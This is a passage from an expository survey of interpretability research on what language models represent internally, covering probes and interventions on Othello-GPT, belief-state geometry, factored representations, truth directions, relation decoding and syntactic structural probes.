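Whether a code counts as linear depends on which feature we say it represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. Newton's formula divides by squared distance, so describing the neuron as a linear code for squared distance is closer to what the model does.

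A score of 99% is less impressive if most squares are easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The mine-or-yours linear probe closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, as much as a nonlinear probe does, so it must be picking up the effects of flipping, the hardest part of the game to follow.

### Editing the board

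A probe can decode the board accurately even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that their nonlinear probe decoded a different state for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. They adjusted the vectors at the last token position step by step, using the probe's gradient, and repeated the edit over several layers so that later layers wouldn't undo it.

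If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, the test took the model's top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Edits to ordinary positions gave 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially hard to explain by memorised sequences, because no training sequence leads to such a board.

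Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}$$

Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction gave only 0.02. Moving along these directions changes the predictions in the way the rules of Othello require, so the directions are more than a convenient summary of the activations.

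The model's internal board doesn't account for everything the model does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as describing a two-step procedure, in which the model first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move on, all the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the internal board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the model combines several methods.

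The probes also treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are separate concepts, and looks for structure that the directions share. If the model builds "C4 is mine" from a part for C4 and a part for "mine", a list of separate directions doesn't show how those parts combine, even though each direction works as a probe.

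### Fewer layers than steps

An ordinary program would store the board and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this within its layers, because it has eight of them and a game can last 60 moves. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied the same problem in a simpler setting. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

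$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A light switch is an automaton with two states and two inputs, "toggle" and "leave". A recurrent network can apply the automaton's rule one input at a time. Liu and colleagues use *shortcut* to mean a way of getting the same answers with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

One shortcut combines the inputs with one another before applying them to any state. If the inputs are toggle, leave, toggle, toggle, the first layer combines the first pair into toggle and the second pair into leave. The second layer combines those two results into a single toggle. Each layer doubles the stretch of text covered, so 100 inputs take about seven layers. Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind exists for every finite automaton. The vectors in its middle layers represent changes of state rather than states.

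A transformer needs only one layer to track the light switch. An attention head that weights all inputs equally computes the proportion that are toggles, and the perceptron can then compute whether the number of toggles is odd. Many other automata also have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input, though some need enormously wide layers. An automaton that tracks every reordering of five objects almost certainly has no such shortcut.

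These proofs show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces such weights, Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, at least one model predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences. But training was unstable, and these figures come from the best of 20 runs.

The models were also brittle. Accuracy on the light switch fell when toggles became more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network made no errors in either test. The transformers' errors would make sense if they were counting toggles. If half of 100 inputs are toggles on average, nearly every training sequence contains between 35 and 65 of them. A perceptron can learn which of those numbers are odd without learning anything about 80. Liu and colleagues checked accuracy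 against the number of toggles and found that it dropped at unusual counts, as expected, although they did not trace the full mechanism inside the network.

If this explanation is right, the model internally represents a count, which is an ordered quantity, while the automaton has only two arbitrary states. A model can answer correctly about a state without storing that state, so even if Klein is right that language models track a simple abstract machine, we still don't know what format they use to track it. Training can also change the method a model uses. When Liu and colleagues had transformers write out intermediate states and favour recent tokens, the models learned the step-by-step solution and handled longer sequences.

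### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello the moves determine the board exactly, but most texts leave the reader uncertain about something. A *hidden Markov model* is a simple way to generate such data. It moves at random among states that an observer can't see, and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. The observer's *belief* is a list giving the probability that the model is in each state.

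Suppose there are two states, A and B, which start at even odds. State A emits a 0 nine times in ten and otherwise a 1, while state B emits a 0 two times in ten. After a 0, the belief in A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

Suppose also that each state persists to the next step with probability 0.8. The process will be in A next time if it is in A now and stays, or is in B now and switches:

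$$0.82 \times 0.8 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.69$$

Repeating these two steps gives the belief after any sequence:

| Symbols so far | Belief in A at the last symbol | Forecast of A for the next step | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0, 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1, 0 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
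| 1, 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 contain the same symbols but lead to different forecasts, because the latest symbol counts for more. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one. If $\eta$ is the forecast as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix that gives the chance of emitting $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, then

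$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. They reasoned that a model trained to predict such sequences would need to keep track of $\eta$.

When a process has three states, a forecast gives each state a probability and can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible forecasts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3, then used linear regression to map its final 64-dimensional residual stream vectors to the three probabilities. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

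A regression with 64 inputs can sometimes produce an impressive picture from data with little real structure, so they ran controls. A map fitted on a fifth of the data worked about equally well on the rest. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point, the regression put everything at the centre of the triangle.

The Mess3 fractal could just be the model's next-symbol predictions in another form, since different forecasts generally go with different next-symbol probabilities, as in the two-state example. A process that repeats "0, 1, random bit" forever can test this explanation, because different forecasts can give the same next-symbol probabilities. If an observer joins partway through and sees 0, 1, the next symbol must be the random bit, and the one after it must be 0. If the observer instead sees 1, 0, the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0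 or 1, but the one after it is 1 three times in four. A model that discarded this difference would predict the next symbol just as well, but would be worse at predicting the one after it.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. Distances in the recovered geometry matched distances between beliefs well (an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). But no single layer held the whole geometry, and the regression recovered it only from the vectors of all layers joined end to end. No attention head or neuron receives that joined vector, so the result shows that the information is present, but not that any one part of the model uses the whole belief.

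A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit task without the linear readout, so the readout is a result of training rather than a requirement of the task. Other researchers had edited a model's representation of the Othello board, but Shai and colleagues did not edit the belief representations. They also leave open whether the model updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above.

These beliefs are a good example of an analogue format, since the point halfway between two corners represents even odds. They form a triangle because three probabilities that add up to one have only two degrees of freedom, whereas the triangle in the toy models of superposition was a way to fit three rarely active features into two dimensions.

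### Worlds made of parts

A belief over $d$ states takes $d - 1$ dimensions, which quickly becomes too many if the world contains several things that change at once. One remedy is to represent the parts separately. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) found early signs of this in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*. They trained small transformers to fill in hidden squares in grids of arbitrary tokens, where fixed groups of tokens formed objects and some objects formed larger ones, as eyes and a mouth form a face. Partway through the network, vectors for tokens that belonged together moved close to one another, and editing these vectors showed that the network used them in its predictions.

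Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, turned the idea into two hypotheses that predict different numbers of dimensions. Suppose that the world has $N$ parts, or factors, and that factor $n$ has $d_n$ states. A *joint* representation assigns a probability to every combination of states. A *factored* one keeps a separate belief about each factor, in subspaces at right angles to one another:

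$$D_{\text{joint}} = \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1, \qquad D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1)$$

| Three-state factors | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 8 | 6,560 | 16 |

Eight small factors would already overflow the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss if it represented them jointly.

The smaller code loses no information if the factors are independent given the observed tokens. For example, if two two-state factors each have a 0.9 chance of being in their first state, multiplying their probabilities gives the four joint probabilities: 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01.

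The experiment combined five factors with three latent dimensions each: three versions of Mess3 and two processes that need a slightly more general kind of hidden state. At every step, each factor emitted a symbol, and the model received only a single token number from 0 to 431 that encoded all five symbols. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the model's activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. By the same measure, the factored hypothesis predicts 10 dimensions and the joint hypothesis predicts 135.

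A model with a 480-dimensional stream gave similar results, so the earlier result probably wasn't due to the 120-dimensional stream lacking room for the joint code. The results were also similar when the factors formed a chain, with each one's behaviour depending on the symbols from those before it.

To test whether the factors had separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied one factor's symbols at a time while holding the other four fixed. The five sets of activations took up a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions. This count can't show that the subspaces are at right angles, because two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. They therefore also measured the overlap between subspaces directly, and found that it fell sharply during training for each factor's two main dimensions.

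The separation begins in the embedding table. The trained rows vary in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to represent three symbols with three values each and two with four values each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3). Training arranged the rows by the hidden symbols that each token number stands for.

### The cost of factoring

Shai and colleagues then made the factored code inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random ends up with beliefs in which the factors are correlated. Suppose a genuine token would raise the belief in each of two factors from 0.5 to 0.9, and the observer thinks the token is equally likely to be genuine or random. Averaging the two cases gives joint probabilities of 0.53, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.13. Each factor's own probability is 0.7, so a factored code would imply 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. The factored code loses the information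 that either both factors have moved or neither has, which makes its predictions less accurate.

At every noise level, up to half of all tokens, the models' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, they stayed near ten. With more noise, the models slowly added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of a built-in preference for factoring, even when it makes predictions worse. A more general preference for learning whatever reduces the loss fastest could produce the same sequence, because the models would learn the separate factors before the weaker ties between them. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less sharp pattern, so the preference is not specific to attention.

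### From built worlds to ordinary text

When researchers build the world a model is trained on, they can predict how the model will represent it before they examine the model. The factored hypothesis, for example, made a prediction that could have been wrong by more than a hundred dimensions. Researchers can also change one rule at a time, as *MetaOthello* (2026) does with a family of games that differ in their starting boards, legal moves or rules for updating the board. And they can tell when they have chosen a poor feature to probe for. If Othello-GPT had learned from ordinary text, a researcher who got 75% accuracy when probing for black against white might have had no reason to try another feature.

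But these worlds are far tidier than text, and even within Othello, the board was harder to decode when the model was trained on human games. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, which are fewer and less varied than the random ones. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games.

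The belief experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens in 2024, and five factors in 2026. The full set of beliefs for natural language would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify how. Factors also may not stay at right angles in models trained on natural language. All five factors in the 2026 experiments were active at every token, whereas most features of text are absent most of the time, and directions in the toy models of superposition overlap when features are this sparse.

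*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in such experiments determines the entire language, so a model has nothing else to learn. Its alternative is to have a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden process with eight states steers the model in one of eight directions. The researcher then knows one of the variables behind the text, but not the rest.

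*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and describes its results as preliminary. It also warns that several ordinary features can tile a region so that it falsely looks like a space of beliefs. In that case, the best single feature predicts just as well as a position in the space. Researchers could check the shape in Mess3 against the true probabilities, but they don't have these for a variable such as the topic of a conversation.

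## Probes and interventions on large language models

Researchers apply the two tests that worked on Othello-GPT, probes and interventions, to large language models. They test one property at a time, such as where a city lies or whether a statement is true, because these models have no equivalent of the Othello board to check the activations against square by square. A probe shows whether the activations contain information about the property, and an intervention shows whether the model uses that information.

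*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early study that combined probing with intervention. Researchers trained a probe on a recurrent network's activations to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They then used the probe to adjust the activations, and the network chose the right verb more often. The review follows an account on which activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can be wrong. The adjustment is relevant to all three conditions, including the last, because correcting an activation can only help if it was wrong before.

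### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues, who want every claim tied to a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset, turn these tests into a definition. Let $e(x)$ be the activation at that location for the text $x$, and $y(x)$ the feature's true value. The feature has *formed* there, in linear form, if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ keep the average error over the dataset within a stated tolerance:

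$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(W e(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If $\ell$ counts mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, this means a linear probe is right at least 95% of the time. The model *uses* the feature if a specified change to $e(x)$ alters the output as a different value of the feature would have.

Under this definition, the claim that language models represent truth is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that a linear probe at layer 15 of Llama 2 13B, applied at the full stop, can separate true from false statements about cities.

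A model can form a feature without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several reasons why a probe might score well on a property the model doesn't use. The probe may detect something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Later layers may not use the information the probe reads. A powerful enough probe can also fit noise.

### What a good score is worth

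Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on powerful probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A *control task* keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For parts of speech, it gives each distinct word a random tag, so that "keys" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe that predicts them correctly has presumably memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

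Probes can get many random tags right by memorising them. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74% of the random tags right, compared with 94% of the real ones. But the paper's other tests suggested that this was its *most* selective probe, so the paper questions the control task. The random tags depend only on the word, and activations carry plenty of information about which word they belong to, so some of that 74% may come from the activations rather than from memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

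Newer controls test for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and retrains the probe. The original probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

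A random-label control can't reveal that a probe is detecting the wrong property. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, trained a probe to tell reasoning problems from factual questions in a small Qwen model, and it was 99.75% accurate. It passed the random-label control, with accuracy falling to 49%. But a classifier that used only which words each prompt contained, and no activations, reached 96%, so the probe may have detected little more than the vocabulary of mathematics problems.

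### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter model. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit. The error in the last two columns is the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true location or date than it places the item itself, so guessing would give 0.5.

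| Names | $R^2$, linear probe | $R^2$, nonlinear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
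| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes hardly improve on linear ones, so a dot product can recover the information the probes find. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the probes' scores, which is a good reason to name the dataset in any claim.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe might create the map instead of finding it in the model. Suppose the model has separate directions for "in France", "in Norway" and "in Kenya", and nothing else about geography. A latitude probe can weight these directions by 46, 62 and 0, the countries' approximate latitudes, and sum the results. It will place every French town near the latitude of central France and score very well, though the model has only separate country labels. In the terms used earlier, this representation would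 be closer to nominal than analogue.

Leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data tests this, because the probe then cannot learn the number that goes with that country. The last column shows the results when whole blocks (countries, states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years) are left out. The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below 0.5. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, and their caution is justified because broader labels such as "in Scandinavia" could produce the same result. The results for dates worsen much less.

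The researchers also looked for single neurons that act like the probes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed. Setting a "space" neuron to zero cut the probability of "Europe" to about a fifth after a phrase about one of the oldest cities there. That phrase was among the ten worst-affected contexts, so the result is weak evidence of the neuron's usual importance. Neither experiment tested whether moving a city along the latitude direction shifts the model's answers accordingly.

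Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to that experiment. In two smaller models, they pushed the activations for a place name towards or away from the position that a probe associated with its true coordinates. This affected next-word prediction and a task that depends on geography. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects to how they scored the answers. It argues that because these models learned to predict likely text, the test should compare an intervention's effect with an answer's probability, not its truth. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, report probe and intervention evidence that models represent the positions of objects in scenes whose layout is given in the text.

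### Truth, and how patching finds it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first used *activation patching* to find which of Llama 2's activations affect whether it labels a statement true or false. They gave the model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which it should complete with "FALSE". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved every activation. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt, each time replacing the activation at one position and layer with the corresponding saved one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE".

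Three groups of activations mattered. The first was over the city's name and probably identifies the city. The second was at the very end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. The third was over the end of the statement and its full stop, where Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth.

They compared two ways of finding a direction there. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, searches for the direction that best separates true from false statements. The other method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answers moved. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse.

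| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
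| Likely and unlikely text | Regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model, intervening with one has several times the effect of intervening with the other. The best direction for reading a feature needn't be the best one for changing it, as an example like the earlier one with the "cat" and "happy" vectors shows. If truth lies along (1, 0) and some other feature along (1, 1), the best probe for truth is again (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of truth and removes one unit of the other feature. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements gives (1, 0), as long as the other feature is equally common in both groups.

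The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple account based on truth. Its direction came from text that contained likely and unlikely words but no true or false statements, yet it still changed the answers considerably. This may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely (the correlation is 0.95 in the 70B model). Truth and likelihood diverge in negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on these.

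*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model that only predicts text would keep track of truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, then tracking whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

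### One direction or a cone

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked whether truth might occupy more than one direction. They searched for up to five perpendicular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ such that every mixture with non-negative weights would work as a truth direction:

$$r = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

In two dimensions, these mixtures fill a wedge, and in more dimensions a cone. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. The search favoured vectors that produced "Yes" when added to false statements, produced "No" when removed from true ones, and left unrelated responses alone. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one and $x$ is a column of numbers,

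$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over random mixtures from each cone:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
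| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

These figures show that several perpendicular directions can each control the answer, at least in the larger models, but it is less clear that all of them concern truth. A direction that just meant "say yes" would pass both parts of the test, since adding it would turn "No" into "Yes" and removing it could turn "Yes" into "No". Asking some questions in reverse, so that "No" is the answer for a true statement, would help distinguish truth directions from "say yes" directions. This concern applies less to Marks and Tegmark's directions because they come from plain statements with no question attached.

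Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed an existing truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to list the features that weigh most in the probe and those that most affect the model's answers. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. Removing the features only on the probe's list mostly changed the probe's output.

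### Facts as linear maps

"Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links a subject to an object through a relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that for some relations, a single linear map takes the model from one to the other. If $s$ is the residual stream at the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the object, then

$$o \approx W s + b$$

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" uses a linear map $W$ to approximate how a model gets from a subject's vector $s$ to an object's vector $o$. The paper calculates $W$ from how small changes in $s$ change $o$ in the model itself, averaged over a few examples, rather than fitting it to the answers as a probe would. A good map must predict the same objects as the model. It must also work as an intervention, so that a change to the "Miles Davis" vector calculated from $W$ makes the model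 predict "guitar". This worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but under 30% of stars and their constellations.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked this difference to the training data. They counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the text used to train two OLMo models, whose developers publish the data and copies of the models saved during training. Across 24 relations, the average count correlated with the intervention's success at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone. Success was nearly complete once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The stage of training at which a model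 reached that number made little difference.

Models know frequent facts well, but the constellation results suggest that linearity is not just a sign of this knowledge. The larger OLMo names the right constellation 84% of the time after a few examples, but the intervention works only 44% of the time. Each star appears with its constellation about 21 times. The model must recall the constellations in a way that one linear map doesn't capture, perhaps star by star, but nobody has shown how.

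The link between frequency and linearity is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measurements of how linear a relation is to estimate how often a name occurred in the training data. About 70% of the time, the estimate was within a factor of ten. The method sometimes fails oddly. It estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, while the true figure was 27,094. Lee and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether frequency *causes* the linear form. The obvious experiment would be to train otherwise identical models on more or fewer copies of the same facts.

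A model may similarly form a representation of the relation between a category and its members but make little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded these relations in all four models it studied, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. But in Qwen3 14B, the directions that decoded the relation reasonably well often had little effect on the model's output.

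### Distances in a syntax tree

The properties discussed so far each belong to a single vector, but grammar concerns relations between words, and the best-known probe for it reads pairs of vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of links between them in the sentence's tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the words "cabinet" and "are" are adjacent but three links apart, by way of "to" and "keys". The tree and the full set of distances determine each other.

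The *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distance between two transformed vectors match the number of links $d_{ij}$:

$$\lVert (h_i - h_j)B \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Squaring allows the distances between words to match the tree exactly. For example, "keys" can sit at the origin, with each link in the tree represented by a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. If the links from "keys" to "are", "keys" to "to" and "to" to "cabinet" have the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, then "are" is at $a$ and "cabinet" is at $b + c$. Their difference, $a - b - c$, has a squared length of 3, which is the number of links between the two words. Unsquared distances can't match the tree exactly. "The", "to" and "are" are each one link from "keys" and two links from one another, so "keys" would have to lie exactly halfway between every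 two of them, which is impossible for three separate points.

Researchers score the probe by linking the words into the tree with the shortest total distance and counting how many links match the real tree. The distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains.

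A syntactic probe may parse the sentence itself instead of extracting structure already encoded in the model's representations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) points out that such a probe differs from a parser mainly in the researcher's purpose. Keeping the probe linear limits how much of the parsing it can do. Lee and colleagues describe a nonlinear version that recovers trees more accurately in several languages, which could mean either that linear probes fail to detect some of the encoded structure or that the nonlinear probe is a better parser.

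Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with more accurate trees are better at grammar, as one might expect if models rely on these trees. They trained the structural probe and two related probes on each of 32 models, then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differ in one point of grammar. The structural probe's score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in grammatical accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant, and it had no predictive value for subject-verb agreement. In individual sentences, whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one from "keys" to "are", matched whether the model preferred the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

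This is a serious problem for anyone who uses probe scores to measure a model's grasp of grammar, but models may still use syntax, because a probe can miss a link that the model detects by other means. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested directly whether BERT, a model that fills in missing words, uses syntax. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap takes "was" if only the dog is falling and "were" if both the boy and the dog are. Tucker and colleagues adjusted BERT's vectors until a probe read out the syntax tree for one meaning or the other, then ran the remaining layers. The results suggested that BERT uses something like tree distance to choose the missing word. A version of BERT trained to answer questions showed no such effect. A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), found that models store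 syntactic information redundantly. An intervention can therefore change the copy that the probe reads while the model relies on another. Using a probe designed to read all the copies, the follow-up found signs of syntax use that earlier methods had missed.

### Does the model compute the distances?

Even Tucker and colleagues' result leaves open whether any part of the model compares two words' vectors in the way the probe does. On Shea's criterion, that comparison is what would make the distances a structural representation. Multiplying out the squared distance shows what an attention head could do with them:

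$$\lVert (h_i - h_j)B \rVert^2 = \lVert h_i B\rVert^2 + \lVert h_j B\rVert^2 - 2\,h_i B B^{\top} h_j^{\top}$$

The last term has the same form as a query-key score, with $BB^{\top}$ in place of the head's matrix $M$. In the example, this dot product counts the links shared by the paths from "keys" to the two words. A head at "cabinet" that used it would score "the" at 2 and "to" at 1, although both are one link from "cabinet", so it would be using the tree but not the distances. To get the distances, it would also need the squared length of each earlier word's vector, which a perceptron would have to compute beforehand. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Tucker and colleagues compared $B$ with the matrices of real heads to see whether any match.

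Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build trees from residual-stream vectors instead of using linguists' trees. They measure the distance between the vectors at every pair of positions and link each token to the most similar token before it. The links always form a tree, which they use to study how a layer arranges the text. In one test, they count how many of the tree's connected groups of four tokens are consecutive in the text. If seven tokens form a chain, each linked to the one before, all such groups are consecutive. If the last six tokens all link to the first instead, only one group in 20 is.

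In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rises until about the middle layers and then falls. It drops when the token order is scrambled, so it does not come only from linking neighbouring tokens. In checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, small groups became detectable early in training and larger ones later.

StructLens involves no training, so it avoids the risk of a probe that learns to parse. But it would find a tree in any set of vectors, even random ones, so finding one is not evidence against Klein's claim that trees are unavailable to these models. The distances also include differences in vector length, which normalisation mostly removes before the next block processes the vectors. In a pilot study, the trees helped in some settings to choose which layers to delete from a model. Sakajo and colleagues don't test whether the model uses the links.

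### Changing part of a vector

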